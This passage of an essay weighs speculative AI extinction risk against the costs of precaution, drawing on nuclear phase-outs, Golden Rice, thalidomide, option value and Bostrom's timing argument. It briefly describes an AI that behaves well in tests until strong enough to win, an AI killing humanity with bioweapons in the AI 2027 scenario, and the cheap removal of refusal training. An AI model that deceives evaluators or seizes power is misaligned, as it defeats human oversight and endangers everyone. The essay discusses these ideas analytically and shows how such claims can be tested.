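These mistakes are a good reason to discount Pinker's views on how capable AI will become. They matter much less for his view that a capable AI would have no reason to kill anyone, a separate claim that progress in mathematics doesn't test.

Pinker replied on November 23 with an essay that opens with the extinction scenario from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast that Alexander helped to write. In one of the forecast's two endings, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and uses drones to kill the survivors. Pinker points out that 2027 was only six weeks away and that the forecasters had called it the most likely year. But they meant the most likely year for AI to match human abilities. The extinction comes three years later in the story, and their median estimates were also later than 2027.

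A story this detailed is almost certainly wrong in some respect. If it has ten steps and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before, the whole story has an 11 percent chance of being true. This supports Pinker's complaint, in the passage Marginal Revolution published, that people who fear extinction add "one dubious assumption after another". Cowen wrote there that his view was not far from Pinker's. But refuting one story doesn't refute the general claim, because the same thing may happen in other ways. If there are five separate routes with a 2 percent chance each, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10 percent.

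Pinker's phrase "moods with decimal points", which Robbins quotes, fairly describes where Alexander's numbers come from, since he has no formula for them. But other people can at least check numbers for consistency. For several years Alexander published predictions with probabilities and counted how many came true, so readers could see whether the things he called 80 percent likely happened about 80 percent of the time. His record on elections and wars can't show that he is right about extinction, but it is some evidence that his probabilities are informative.

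Robbins also noticed how much Pinker and Alexander agree on. Both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies pay for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. The probability of extinction matters when choosing between these measures, because a company can't compensate anyone after an extinction.

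### When speculation earns weight

Every claim about a future catastrophe is speculative, even those that turn out to be true, so it helps to ask whether the person making the claim has stated a mechanism. The mugger hasn't, so nobody can find the weak step in his story. In a later essay on why informed people disagree about AI, Nielsen imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI for help with a deadly virus, and goes through the objections one at a time. Some people doubt that anyone wants to end the world, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did, and police found enough sarin in its possession to kill more than 4 million people. Others expect AI companies to train their systems to refuse, but Nielsen answers that people can remove such training cheaply. He thinks the best objection is that governments and scientists would block the attack by other means, as they have with many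 earlier dangers. A reader may agree with that objection, but can still see which step of the scenario is in dispute.

A clear mechanism can persuade people of a danger before anything has gone wrong. Nielsen gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in normal life. Some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they could spread unchecked. Nobody has made any, but many of the researchers who had been working towards making them have publicly stopped.

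A claim also deserves more weight if it makes predictions that people can check before the disaster. When Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974, they said that sunlight would break the chemicals apart high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. If so, certain chlorine compounds should have been present at that height, and in 1976 balloon instruments found them. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The theory was incomplete, since it hadn't predicted that the loss would be concentrated there, but the balloon measurements could have refuted it and instead supported it.

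Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and critics have told them that their work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complain that these critics offer no standard argument that they could answer. One reader objected that they were wrong to accept only empirical evidence, since a good argument can also change a reasonable person's mind.

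Their complaint is fair when applied to the version of the theory in which a dangerous AI behaves perfectly until it is strong enough to win, because good behaviour in tests can't count against that version. People who hold it need some other prediction, for example that systems will behave worse when they believe nobody is watching, or that researchers will find signs of deception inside a system that behaves well. If careful studies kept failing to find either, they should lower their estimates.

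The last test is whether people with no stake in a scenario have assessed it. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. The American government does something like this for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner and the wind. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to uncover dangers nobody had considered and to reduce excessive pessimism about implausible ones.

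Insurers have good reason to keep the people who write scenarios apart from the underwriters, because detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that America and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. The average answer was 0.14 percent. A second group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would then break off at 0.47 percent, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them alone.

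Underwriters have another advantage over most people who estimate the chance of extinction, because they lose money when they are wrong. This advantage holds for a bomb in Atlanta or an AI that shuts down a power grid, but not for extinction, because an insurer could sell coverage against it for a dollar and never have to pay.

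## What caution costs and whether it can be reversed

If a disputed danger deserves some weight, a government may decide to hold a technology back until it knows more, but doing so can also cause deaths. Economists have tried to count these deaths in several cases, and each count depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the restriction.

### Closing reactors

Scott Aaronson blamed opponents of nuclear power for much of today's climate crisis, but he didn't measure the damage. Researchers could measure some of it after 2011, when Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in response to the Fukushima accident in Japan.

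In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha compared Germany as it was with a simulated Germany that had kept its reactors running. They trained a machine learning program on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and transmission limits (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. In a 2019 draft, they had estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and a higher total cost of about $12 billion.

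These figures depend on what replaced the reactors. Jarvis and colleagues allowed for the extra wind and solar power that Germany built after 2011, and still found that coal replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates 24,000 deaths in total, assuming that fossil fuels, nearly all coal, replaced almost all the lost output. Germany could also have closed its coal plants first. Columbia University's State of the Planet (2019) reports Kharecha and Sato's estimate that doing so even then could have prevented up to 16,000 early deaths.

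Jarvis and colleagues conclude that someone would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a bad accident would cost €200 billion, close to the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. Even if the closures cost €3 billion a year, they pay for themselves only if they lower the yearly chance of such an accident by 1.5 percentage points. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents that released very large amounts of radiation. At that rate, the ten or so reactors that Germany closed by 2019 would have had about a 0.1 percent chance of one each year, so an accident would have to cost about €3 trillion for the closures to break even.

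Japan stopped all its reactors after Fukushima and imported more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared the largest cities in regions where prices rose by different amounts, up to 38 percent. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014, slightly more than the 1,232 that officials attributed to the evacuation around the plant. The industry publication World Nuclear News reported in *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* that nobody had died as a direct result of the accident.

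The Japanese estimate assumes that nothing else made winters deadlier in the cities with the steepest price rises. But officials were also urging people to save electricity, for example, and if they urged harder in those cities, some deaths caused by the campaign would be wrongly attributed to prices. The comparison with the evacuation is also of limited use for judging the shutdown, because the evacuation deaths had already happened or would have happened without it. We would need to know how many deaths the shutdown prevented by making a second accident less likely, which the study doesn't estimate.

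### Golden Rice

Golden Rice carries added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds children and makes them more likely to die of infections such as measles. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) calculate what India lost by not introducing the rice between 2002 and 2012. Even with pessimistic assumptions about its benefits, they find that the rice would have saved about 204,000 healthy years of life annually, or 2 million over the decade (1.4 million if later years count for less). About three-quarters of the benefit would have come from preventing death and permanent eye damage, which a later approval can't reverse.

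The result depends on the rice being ready in 2002, which the anthropologist Glenn Stone disputes. In 2016 he said the rice had still not succeeded in test plots in the Philippines, where the leading research was, and that nobody had applied for approval there. According to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, activists destroyed one test plot, in 2013, which probably made little difference. The first version also contained only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice, and scientists published a version with up to 23 times as much only in 2005.

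Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that they took the date from experienced breeders, and that regulation slowed the breeding. Regulators assess each insertion of the new genes separately, so breeders chose one and spent years crossing it into local varieties. Testing many insertions at once would have been faster, but the rules made it very expensive. This is a good answer to the complaint that the rice wasn't ready, but it doesn't show how much of the delay regulation caused. If Indian farmers could not have had useful seed before 2009, about 600,000 healthy years of life were lost to the delay up to 2012, rather than 2 million.

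Abi Olvera has estimated that two decades of delay in introducing genetically enhanced rice killed about 106,000 children worldwide and blinded at least 210,000, according to Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026). Blaming Greenpeace for all of the deaths, as the headline does, assumes that the rice would otherwise have reached those children on time. Deaths from vitamin A deficiency have also fallen a lot since the 1990s, so any estimate based on the old totals will be too high.

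### The drug America did not approve

Waiting sometimes works very well. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell asked the American government for permission to sell thalidomide. The law gave officials 60 days to object, after which the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, demanded better evidence and returned it as incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, the 60 days began again, which kept the drug off the market. She was still asking questions 14 months after the first application, when the German maker withdrew the drug because of birth defects.

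Thalidomide harmed about 5,000 babies in West Germany, which had roughly a quarter as many births a year as the United States, so equally heavy use could have harmed about 20,000 American babies. The number would probably have been lower, since American sales would have started three years later than German ones. The United States had 17 known cases, all babies of women who got the drug abroad or from doctors to whom the company had given samples.

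Delaying thalidomide did little harm because doctors had other sedatives. Delaying a drug for an otherwise untreatable cancer would have done more. In 1962 Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman later calculated that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year fell by more than half, and he attributed most of the fall to the law. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless, but patients went without others that could have helped them.

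### When waiting is worth paying for

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when it makes sense to delay an irreversible decision, such as flooding a wild valley to build a dam. Going ahead removes the chance to act on what people learn later. Keeping that chance has a value, called *option value*, even when going ahead looks good on average.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. If it is harmless, it brings 100 units of benefit, and if it is harmful, it does 60 units of damage. Waiting a year reduces the benefit by 10 units.

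| Choice | If harmless | If harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now, with no way back | +100 | −60 | +20 |
| Wait, learn which it is, then decide | +90 | 0 | +45 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | +90 | −60 | +15 |
| Go ahead now, withdraw it after a year if harmful | +100 | −5 | +47.5 |

If waiting reveals the truth about the danger, it more than doubles the average result. Here, that information adds 30 units to the average result of waiting. But if people can withdraw the technology before it does much damage, starting at once and learning from use is slightly better, as Wildavsky would advise.

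Thalidomide fits the second row, since the damage was permanent and the information arrived within 14 months. Japan's shutdown partly fits, because regulators used the time to write stricter safety standards that each reactor had to meet before restarting. Germany's closures did not depend on anything officials might learn, so they had no option value of this kind.

Wesseler and Zilberman use the same idea to infer how much harm India's government must have feared. They value the rice at $2.76 billion if India introduced it at once and nothing went wrong. They assume an even chance that the fears would prove unfounded and an average wait of ten years to find out. The option of waiting is then worth about $1.07 billion, so a government that prefers to wait is acting as if introducing the rice would do at least $1.7 billion of harm, about 85 times the cost of the programme. This figure includes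 political trouble with voters and campaigners as well as any medical harm.

Their formula also implies that waiting for new information is more attractive the sooner it is due, so opponents gain most by raising a fresh objection just before a decision. If they can do this every time, a series of short, reasonable-looking delays can add up to decades.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described a problem with waiting for evidence. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Nobody could then have regulated cars with traffic jams or smog in mind, and by the time those appeared,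 people had built suburbs that they could reach only by car.

Officials who act early may forbid the wrong thing, but if they wait for harm, they may no longer be able to do much about it. Collingridge's advice for this dilemma was to prefer technologies that people can correct later, and to keep alternatives available. For example, a hospital that uses an AI system for diagnosis could keep training doctors to work without it, which costs money every year but lets the hospital drop the system if it turns out to be unreliable.

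### The price of a year

Suppose that 100,000 people die for each year a new technology is delayed, and that the technology might cause a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. A year's delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 100,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 80,000. If a year of safety research cut the risk from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, it would save 8 million expected lives, 80 times the number lost to the delay.

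On these figures, almost any delay that reduces the danger is worth it. If researchers learn nothing from the extra year, the probability stays the same and 100,000 people die because of the delay. Everyone else would still get one more year before facing the danger, which a count of lives leaves out. But anyone who thinks that is a good enough reason to wait this year will have the same reason next year, so they are arguing against building the technology at all.

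Delay can also let a less careful developer finish first. Suppose a careful company's AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, a careless rival's has a 10 percent chance, and the rival has a 20 percent chance of finishing first. The total risk is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 percent. If the careful company takes a year to lower its own risk to 4 percent, but the rival's chance of finishing first rises to 50 percent, the total risk becomes 7 percent, which adds 80 million expected deaths. The pause would have reduced the risk only if the rival's chance had stayed below one in three, or if the rival had paused too. This is Andreessen's argument about China, and it is also why the AI employees who petitioned the American government in 2026 wanted tools for slowing all developers at once.

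The technology might also have prevented other disasters. If it would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction from war or engineered germs, each year without it adds 8 million expected deaths, and a delay has to lower the technology's own risk by about 1 in 990 to be worthwhile. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) concludes that delaying superhuman AI tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is high compared with other extinction risks. This is a useful guide because a high risk leaves more room for improvement, but it would not justify a delay on this ground if nobody knew how to lower that risk. McAleese also mentions a *hardware overhang*, in which computing power builds up during a pause, so that AI improves very suddenly when work resumes.

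### Slower adoption

Governments can slow the adoption of a technology without banning it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to give it up. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if it continues to look safe.

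Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises by 3 percent a year, the damage from an industry that can't give the technology up is about a third larger after ten years. At 20 percent a year, it is about six times as large. The benefits grow equally fast, but a society that waits a few years and finds the technology safe can still enjoy most of them, because the most productive years are still ahead.

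In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage. A single rule for every industry helps but usually isn't enough, so a government might allow AI in advertising years before it allows AI to run a power grid. The model assumes that evidence of danger appears while withdrawing the technology can still help, so it applies less well to a danger that shows up only once the technology is in wide use.

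### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom's urn of inventions is a well-known argument for caution, but he has recently made a case for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superhuman AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die unless medicine improves enormously, and he thinks AI could bring that improvement. Suppose a woman has 40 years left and expects to live 1,000 years if AI goes well. If she only wants to maximise her expected lifespan, she should accept any risk of immediate death below 96 percent.

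This means a year's delay must reduce risk by much more to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI would save nearly all of them, the delay has to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 60 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points, instead of 1 in 80,000. Waiting can still be right. For example, if safety research would lower the risk by 5 points in the first year, 1 point in the second and half a point in the third, the best delay is two years. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop a highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. This plan makes sense if researchers learn much more from studying the finished system than from preparing in advance. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

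The case for speed depends on two large assumptions. One is that AI would greatly extend lives, which also led to the highest acceptable risks in Jones's model. The other is that only people who already exist count, known as the *person-affecting* stance. If the 80 billion future lives that extinction would also prevent count equally, the reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay falls from 0.75 percentage points to less than 0.07. In his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside how to minimise the risk to humanity's future, and that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider it.

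Some people alive today also oppose accelerating AI. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Even for someone who cares only about his own lifespan, the acceptable risk depends on how much he values later years. A person who values the next 20 years much more than the 900 after them would accept a far lower chance of catastrophe than one who values every year the same.

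### Can a ban be undone?

Option value is usually an argument for waiting, because a government can lift a ban later but can't always recall a technology. Wesseler and Zilberman treat a delay as a temporary ban and remark that regulatory decisions are "almost never final". The history of nuclear power partly supports this. Japan had restarted nine reactors by 2019 and five more by the end of 2024. Deschenes notes that South Korea put its planned phase-out on hold. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament decided to close all the country's reactors by 2010. Ten of the twelve were still running that year, when parliament voted to allow replacements.

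Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, and their owners began to dismantle them. At Gundremmingen in Bavaria, which had shut its last reactor at the end of 2021, a demolition crew blew up both cooling towers in October 2025. A new government could repeal the law that required the closures in a few weeks, but building new reactors would take many years and require engineers who have since retired or found other work. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and has had none in operation since, despite several attempts to bring nuclear power back.

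Seeds are much easier to store than reactors, so the obstacles to reviving a genetically modified crop are mostly political and legal. These obstacles can still last a long time. India stopped the release of a modified eggplant in 2010 and has not allowed it since, although farmers in neighbouring Bangladesh have grown it for more than ten years.

Permission can be as reversible as a ban. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021, but a court stopped it in April 2024 after Greenpeace and others sued. Groups on both sides of the dispute report this. GMWatch, which opposes modified crops, says in *GM golden rice could save a million kids a year* that the court found no scientific consensus that the rice was safe. The American Council on Science and Health complains in *Greenpeace's Cruel War on Genetically Engineered Crops Grinds On* that the first batch was ready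 for harvest. Stopping was easy because only limited amounts were growing. It would be much harder to stop growing modified crops in the United States, where nearly all the corn and soybeans are modified.

Scientists quickly ended an early pause in some genetic engineering research. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous germs. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Officials relaxed the rules over the following years as the experiments proved safe. The laboratories and their staff were still there when the pause ended, and the people who had called for it wanted to get back to work.
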